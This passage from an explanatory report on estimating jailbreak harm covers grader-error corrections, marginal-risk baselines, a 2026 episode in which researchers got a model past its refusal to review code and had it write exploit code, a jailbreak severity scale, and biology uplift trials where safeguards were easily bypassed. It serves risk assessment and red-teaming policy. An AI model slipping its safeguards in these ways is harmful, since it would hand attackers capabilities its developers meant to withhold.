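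If people have checked a sample of the replies, an analyst can correct the rate directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let T be the true success rate, c the share of true successes that the grader catches, and f the share of failures that it correctly clears. The reported rate R is made up of the successes it catches and the failures it wrongly passes:

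R = T × c + (1 − T) × (1 − f)

Solving for T gives

T = (R + f − 1) ÷ (c + f − 1)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a paper reports a success rate of 40%, and that its grader catches 95% of true successes and clears 70% of failures. Then

T = (0.40 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15%

Out of 1,000 replies, about 154 are true successes, and the grader marks 146 of them as successes. It also marks 254 of the 846 failures as successes, so it reports a 40% success rate when the true rate is about 15%. For a jailbreak that never worked, the same grader would report a 30% success rate.

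The result depends heavily on f. If the grader clears 65% of failures, the true rate is about 8%, and if it clears 75%, the true rate is about 21%. Analysts therefore need a reasonably large checked sample. In an example with similar error rates, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-labelled replies to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with an unlimited number of machine-graded replies.

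Graders miss some successful jailbreaks and count some failed ones as successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several graders with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the true successes, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were failures. Three general-purpose chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the true successes. A paper that relied on the worst of them could report far too low a success rate.

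A simpler correction is to multiply the reported rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are true successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applied this to several jailbreaks, and in one case the jailbreak with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. But this correction ignores successes the grader missed. Precision also falls when true successes are rarer, so precision measured on one test may not apply to another.

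The full formula can also fail when a grader is barely better than chance, because c + f − 1 is then close to zero and small errors in c or f produce large errors in T. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against using error rates measured on a different model's answers. Doing so in a comparison of two models on biology questions gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Using error rates from a different jailbreak is probably risky as well, since Huang and colleagues found in *JailMeter* that jailbreaks add irrelevant text to replies, which interferes with grading.

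At best, the correction recovers the rate the human labellers would have reported. If they couldn't tell a working procedure from one that only looked plausible, the corrected rate doesn't separate the two either.

### Whether an attacker can repair a flawed answer

A flawed answer may still be useful to an attacker. A trained chemist might notice a wrong quantity and correct it, and a programmer can often fix code that doesn't run. So q depends on who reads the answer as well as what it contains.

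However, as with s, the people with the highest q often have the least uplift. Suppose a usable answer raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points and an expert's by half a point, and that q is 0.1 for the novice and 0.8 for the expert. Multiplying q by the uplift gives 0.5 points for the novice and 0.4 for the expert. Combining the expert's q with the novice's uplift would give four points, an overestimate that is eight times the novice's figure and ten times the expert's.

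The objection is strongest for people who have general training but lack some particular piece of knowledge. It is also stronger when mistakes show up quickly. Faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, whereas an error in a laboratory procedure may take weeks to appear and considerable skill to trace. Trials with human participants are needed to measure how often people recover from bad answers.

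The argument that newer models lose less capability has more direct support. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on a meaningful loss when arguing that a model is safe. For short factual questions to a leading model, it seems sensible to set t close to zero unless someone has measured it for that jailbreak. The value of t is more uncertain for long tasks. The 40% loss comes from one preliminary test, so an analyst could see how much the estimate changes as t varies from zero to 40%.

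### What a good quality check includes

A good check uses complete tasks, because a model can answer each question about a procedure correctly and still fail to put the steps together. Before seeing any replies, specialists in the field should write down what a usable result must contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that the lack of such criteria for individual requests had led to misleading conclusions. For code, the check can include running it in a closed test environment.

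The specialists should also grade answers to the same tasks from a version of the model without safeguards, ideally without knowing which version wrote each answer. The unguarded model's score is an estimate of u, and the difference between the two scores gives t. Without this comparison, a poor result could mean that the jailbreak damaged the answers or that the model was never able to do the task. In the second case, the next model may be able to do the task, even if the jailbreak stays the same.

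Outside researchers often can't make this comparison because they don't have unguarded versions of commercial models. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to provide these versions for research. Until developers do, many estimates of q will have to rely on harmless questions or on tasks with easily available answers, as StrongREJECT does. An analyst with no better evidence can use the unguarded model's score as an upper limit for q, or 1 if nobody has measured that score.

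## Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers already have

Even a correct and usable answer adds no harm if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, so an estimate also needs P0, the chance of success at the baseline. Disagreement about the baseline was a large part of a June 2026 dispute that left all users of a leading AI model without access to it for more than two weeks.

### Marginal risk

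Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk that a model adds beyond existing technology, such as web search, or beyond other models. They were writing about open-weight models, but the same reasoning works for a jailbreak. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
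2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without the model.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it can't by itself show that the models add risk. It also can't show that they add none.

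Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models, attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the new models too. The second was fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made these possible for years, but open-weight models let people without any skill produce images of a specific person, and there were already documented victims. They judged this marginal risk to be considerable. Attackers had older tools in both cases, but an older tool keeps the marginal risk low only if it is about as good, and about as easy to use, for the same attacker.

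The conclusion about security flaws dates from early 2024 and needs redoing for current models, which are far better at finding them.

The harm formula has no separate term for the two steps about defences, but they affect the terms it does have. A spam filter that stops half of all scam emails, whoever wrote them, halves both P1 and P0, and so halves the uplift. Defenders may also use the model themselves, which can lower an attacker's chance of success below what it would be if the model didn't exist. The short formula leaves out this effect.

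### The Fable 5 episode

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report at Anthropic's request, describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to deal with the flaws another way. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

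Amazon took its findings to administration officials on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On June 12, after hours of talks, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The controls barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

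Officials gave several reasons for the export controls. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when Anthropic's chief executive refused. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix a problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

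Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none of them surpassed Mythos's level. If both statements were correct, the uplift could have been very large.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also confirmed that there had been no review across government departments and said none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

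Anthropic disputed the uplift from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws shown in the demonstration as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By June 30, Anthropic had tested this more fully and reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

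**Outside assessments.** Moussouris concluded that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, and that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that Anthropic's most capable models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they were uniquely good. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

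In an unconfirmed report, the news site Semafor said the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

### What the comparison with weaker models could show

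Officials and Anthropic disagreed partly because they were discussing different terms in the harm formula. Officials were worried about s, because Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated the public from Mythos's abilities. Anthropic was discussing P1 − P0 for the help that this particular jailbreak had produced. Officials said that a safeguard had failed, and Anthropic said that the failure gave attackers nothing new, and both claims can be true.

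The published evidence supports Anthropic on the narrower point. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit demonstration, the demonstration is no reason to think Fable 5 adds to the danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, and Moussouris's description of the report is consistent with Anthropic's account.

The comparison is weaker evidence of what else the jailbreak could do, because the flaws were known or planted, and apparently easy to find. A test that every model can solve can't show which model is better. A technique that exposed much more of Mythos's ability might have produced the same tie.

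The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, suggested an experiment that would avoid this problem. It would use real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some people, without knowing where the flaw was, would try to exploit the code using Fable 5 and the jailbreak, and others would try using the weaker models. Any difference in their success would be uplift. He expected none and thought the jailbreak claim was baseless. Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't describe such a test, although the company says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

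The government allowed around 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also said that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. These findings are evidence about s, but they don't show whether the original jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

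When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. The classifier therefore probably reduced the expected harm from those flaws very little. It might matter more for flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

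### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The episode led Anthropic to propose a common way of rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July 2026 it published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers only jailbreaks used for hacking. The scale has five levels: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

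The rating depends on four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Help that existing tools or weaker models already give |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | Many kinds of attack | A single vulnerability |
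| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted researcher keeps |

The rater adds up the four scores to get an initial level. Anthropic can then raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

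If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Without this rule, a famous, easy jailbreak that worked on everything could get a high rating from the other three axes while giving attackers nothing they lacked. The harm formula also gives zero when there is no uplift, but the scale adds its scores instead of multiplying them, so an analyst can't convert a severity level into expected harm.

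Capability gain also overlaps with q, because Anthropic lowers the score when a jailbreak produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones. Multiplying by a separate q would count those errors twice, as it would with strict graders.

Log4Shell was a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, made public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that could find it. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak producing the same output would give attackers no capability gain over what they already have, and it would get a 0.

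A rating of 0 here means that the jailbreak adds nothing, though Log4Shell can still harm a company that never fixed it. Defenders can also change the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later. Once most organisations have patched a flaw, attacks are less likely to succeed, with or without the model.

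Ratings therefore need a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. A jailbreak that Anthropic rated 3 in July could be a 1 by December, and an analyst who used the old rating would overstate the jailbreak's uplift.

### Who does the rating, and what it leaves out

One objection to the scale is that developers would rate their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack, which gives them a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is. Companies' private standards also differ so much that one company might give its top severity rating to a jailbreak that another would barely notice.

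The scale reduces this problem by making the criteria public, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it for that reason. But under the rule about zero capability gain, a developer that wants a low rating only has to argue that existing tools could do the same thing, and the other three scores no longer matter. The ban on lowering a rating doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the initial scoring.

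Outsiders who have the jailbroken model's output and the task that produced it can check such a claim by giving the same task to weaker models. In the Fable 5 case, very few people had Amazon's report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports of jailbreaks, rate them with the help of specialists and publish overall statistics. Until one exists, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. The conflict of interest Gleave describes is real, though he has some professional interest in outside testing because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

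The scale also doesn't predict how often attacks will happen. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations spent years using those scores to decide which flaws to fix first, even though research found that choosing by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security researchers later built a separate system to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days.

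Jailbreak ratings also don't estimate how many people will try a technique, which is needed for N and A. They score discoverability and ease of weaponisation, which affect how many people could use it. The ratings take little account of where the model is running, even though the same jailbreak could do much more damage on a system with access to a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot.

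Anthropic designed the scale to help developers and governments decide which jailbreaks need attention first, and it can still be useful for that. For a harm estimate, the written reasons behind the capability gain score are likely to be more useful than the overall level. Those reasons should include which tools the rater compared the model with and what the model could do that those tools couldn't.

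### Open-weight models as a baseline

For many attacks, the strongest alternative to a jailbroken commercial model is an open-weight model, whose developer can't take back downloaded copies. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported that simple attacks got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in 98% to 100% of tests in every high-risk domain they tried, with almost no loss of capability.

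For an attacker who can use such a model, P0 is the chance of success with its help, which may be much higher than the chance with a search engine. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. As a rough guide, a jailbreak of a commercial model more than eight months old would therefore add little for this attacker. A jailbreak of the newest model would add whatever capabilities DeepSeek-V4-Pro lacked.

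The uplift from a jailbreak also ends once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jailbreak of a new model would add $12 million of harm a year, and that an open-weight model reaches the same ability after eight months. The harm may continue after that, but attackers could cause it without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak adds only about $8 million in total. An estimate that kept the baseline fixed for five years would give $60 million.

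The eight-month figure is an average over many tests, and the gap for a particular kind of attack could be longer or shorter. It also compares models, and attackers may not use the best model available to them. Kapoor and colleagues note that some people lack the expertise or computing power to run an open-weight model. Hosting services remove some of that difficulty, but a novice who only knows how to use a popular chatbot may still have a much lower P0 than a skilled criminal. Experiments with human participants can measure this difference better than comparisons between models.

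Commercial models with weak safeguards also raise the baseline of what attackers can already do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that some commercial models are far cheaper to jailbreak than others.

### When every developer can point to another

When several companies offer similar models, assessing each model's marginal risk separately can miss the risk they add together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with any one of three equally capable jailbroken models. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because the attacker could use one of the other two, yet the three models together add eight percentage points.

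The same thing can happen over time. If five successive models each add 1.5 points to what was already available, a rule that allows any increase under two points will let all five through, for a total increase of 7.5 points.

Anthropic's own policy partly works this way. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is much less concerned about flaws that they can. As competing models improve, more of the flaws Fable 5 can find fall into the second group. If every company followed this policy, each company's releases would help justify the next company's.

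Ignoring the baseline would also cause problems. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the industry would have to stop releasing new ones. This is probably close to the truth, because testers keep finding some way around every system's safeguards. Recalls also affect defenders, and Nextgov reported that the National Security Agency was among the organisations that lost access to Mythos.

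An analyst can deal with this by calculating the extra harm twice. For a decision about one model, P0 should include everything else attackers can use, because those alternatives would remain if the model were withdrawn. In the example with three models, the extra harm is then zero. For a rule that would apply to all developers, P0 should leave out every model the rule would cover, which raises the extra harm to eight points. P0 should still include open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because no rule can remove those copies. If one of the three models were open-weight, a rule covering the other two would prevent no harm until they became more capable than the open one.

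## Measuring the extra help in biology experiments

Comparing two models on the same task shows which is better at it, but not how much either would help an attacker, because people differ in how well they use a model's answers. To measure uplift directly, researchers have people attempt a task with and without a model. Much of this work is in biology because of the fear that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus.

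### How an uplift trial works

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that measure how AI changes people's performance relative to a status quo, usually with a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one that can use the internet and one that can use both the internet and a model. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able and motivated, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

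Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a substitute. In a laboratory, this is a harmless task that needs similar skills. In a written study, it can be a set of difficult questions or a plan that specialists mark. The people who score the results should not know which volunteers had a model, because they might favour the group they expect to do better. The volunteers themselves always know, and this may affect how hard they try. Good trials also register their main outcome in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards.

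Most of the trials below used models with some or all safeguards removed, so they approximate the help an attacker would get from a jailbreak that always worked and did not make the answers worse.

### The early trials

The first two large trials found no clear effect. In a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, 36 people worked in teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two unnamed models from 2023. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models still had their safeguards, and their refusals hindered the teams.

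OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the two gains was real, GPT-4 helped the experts more than the students, whereas people usually fear that models will help novices more.

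These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), those with a Claude 4 model scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The groups had only eight to ten people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI developers and credited none of the other six with such a trial. (It presumably counted only recent models, since OpenAI had run one for GPT-4.)

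### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical performance of 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

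Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no scientific instructions. Two couriers collected both groups' samples and mixed them together, so the testers could not tell who had used a model.

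The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models managed it, and so did five without. The other results leaned the other way:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
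| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference. Among individual tasks, only the cell-growing result for regular attenders was statistically significant. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

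People usually quote the 1.42 in the last row. Because so few participants finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks at once. The 1.42 is that model's prediction for a new person attempting a typical task, not a measured improvement in making a virus. For the core sequence, the same method gives 1.32. The pooled analysis uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

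People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average.

### An interval that includes 1

The interval around 1.42 runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Because it includes 1, the result is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the models made no difference. The interval also includes 1.5 and 2, which fit the data about as well as 1 does. The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% chance that the true ratio is above 1.

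The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Using the rate they actually saw, they calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It would have missed a tripling about one time in four.

The trial is more informative about large effects. An improvement of more than 2.6 times on a typical task now looks unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models. The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

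Statistical significance is the wrong test for a harm estimate, which would be better calculated with low, middle and high values, such as 0.74, 1.42 and 2.62. An analyst who enters zero uplift because the interval includes 1 ignores most of what the trial found. The low value means that the models made participants worse at the task, which can happen when people trust bad advice.

Two smaller laboratory studies had too few participants to tell us much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a standard three-day procedure to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 had made no difference, a gap at least this large in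 o1's favour would have occurred by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think studies like theirs should focus on how the help works, because the numbers will usually be too small for a statistical test. In an early version of the study, for instance, ChatGPT often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

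The other study, an eight-person pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, found no sign of uplift. The tasks were fairly basic, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. That left little room for a model to help, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about whether one would help with harder tasks.

### Tests on a computer

Trials on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks with some relevance to weapons. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific training and some programming experience, did longer computer tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. The researchers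 randomly assigned each of these 47 to one condition.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound a little larger than it was. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance has odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a chance of about 18%. The paper reports accuracy of about 5% without models and over 17% with them, so people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often.

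That is still a large effect, and unlike the laboratory result, it is clearly not due to chance. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

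The exception was a virology design task, on which the two groups scored about the same. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the method. This suggests that much of a model's value on such tasks comes from finding the right information, and that an attacker who already has the right paper would gain less.

The very low scores without models also partly explain why the ratio is so large. On several of the tests, people had to pick out every correct statement from a list and got no credit for a partly correct answer. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements, and less often with more. A group that starts near the score expected from guessing can multiply its score several times and still get most questions wrong.

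Safeguards seem to have been a weak obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This figure is based on whether participants mentioned a problem in their written responses, so it isn't a jailbreak success rate. It also describes the models of 2025, whose safeguards were weaker than those on the best-defended models now.

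### Why the laboratory results were weaker

The figures 1.42 and 4.16 are not directly comparable, because one is a ratio of success rates and the other a ratio of odds, and success means something different in each trial. They therefore don't show that a laboratory removes about two thirds of the benefit. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a participant could succeed by copying a correct answer, and 80.5% of those with models said that the models had answered key questions directly. In the laboratory trial, participants worked for weeks on a product that had to pass a physical test, and a mistake at any stage could ruin it.

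One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by working in a laboratory and find hard to put into words. This fits some of the evidence from Hong and colleagues' trial, in which both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something. But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge.

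The ability to question a model also matters, because a novice may not know that an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the failure. People who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so more practice with the models might not have been enough.

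Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in tasks done on a computer. The models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and some probably rejected correct ones.

A third explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often recommended incorrect materials for the DNA task. Participants who had models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a closer analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Lack of tacit knowledge was therefore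 not the only barrier.

A more knowledgeable chatbot would help only a little if lack of practical skill held people back, but a better model might help a great deal if the problem was bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues show a 2026 model recommending the correct materials and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore poor protection.

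Both of these articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on Zhang and colleagues' study. The finding about bad advice seems fairly reliable, because Hong and colleagues had reported the same problem. But people can get correct advice and still fail to complete an experiment, so only a new laboratory trial would show how much the better advice helps.

### Experienced people and newer models

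The people most likely to succeed in a biological attack probably already have some training, so uplift to them matters at least as much as uplift to novices. Most of the evidence about them comes from written tasks.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety published with its release, describes one such trial. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

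The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group. Its protocols had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists do not seem to have added much.

A protocol with four fatal mistakes is as useless as one with seven, except to someone who can find and correct the mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert has a 50% chance of fixing each mistake and a novice has a 10% chance, independently of the others. Going from seven mistakes to four raises the expert's chance of ending up with a working protocol from 0.8% to 6.3%, and the novice's from practically zero to 0.01%. The expert therefore gains several hundred times more than the novice from the same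 improvement in the model's output.

This is a reason to doubt that novices always gain the most, although an expert who could have written a working protocol without help saves only time.

Anthropic has tested newer models in a similar way, although with weaker comparisons. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic asked five teams of three non-experts to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. People are not very good at judging how much a model has helped them. In the laboratory trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

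Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise about protecting crops from disease, in which each biologist worked with someone skilled at using language models. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams led by general biologists beat all three teams led by plant specialists. Anthropic repeated the exercise later in 2026 with Mythos 5.1, and the specialists came out slightly ahead. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With five or six teams in each exercise, the change in ranking could easily be due to chance, but both results suggest that the model made up for much of the specialist knowledge that the general biologists lacked.

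Neither exercise had a group without the model, so neither gives a direct estimate of uplift. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. Some of these mistakes were off by a factor of ten or more.

A laboratory trial with experienced biologists and a late-2026 model would fill the largest gap in this evidence. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. The trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work, and companies released four new leading models while it was running.

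### Using a trial in a harm estimate

The difference in success rates between the two groups, d, already accounts for q and any setback from bad output, because participants in a trial get both good and bad answers. It shouldn't replace P1 − P0 in the harm formula, since that term assumes usable help. To use d in the formula, the analyst only needs to multiply it by s, and to reduce the result further if the jailbreak makes the answers worse.

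The published ratios have to be turned into differences first. If R is the ratio of success rates, then

d = P0 × (R − 1)

A ratio of 1.42 adds 21 percentage points to the success rate on a task that half of people can already do, but 0.42 points on a task that only 1% can do. The ratio therefore can't be converted into an estimate of harm without the baseline success rate.

For the three core laboratory tasks, P0 was 6.6% and the pooled ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This gives a d of about 2.1 percentage points, with a range from −2.0 to 8.9. The true range is wider because the 6.6% is based on only five people who succeeded and is consistent with a rate from roughly 3% to 15%.

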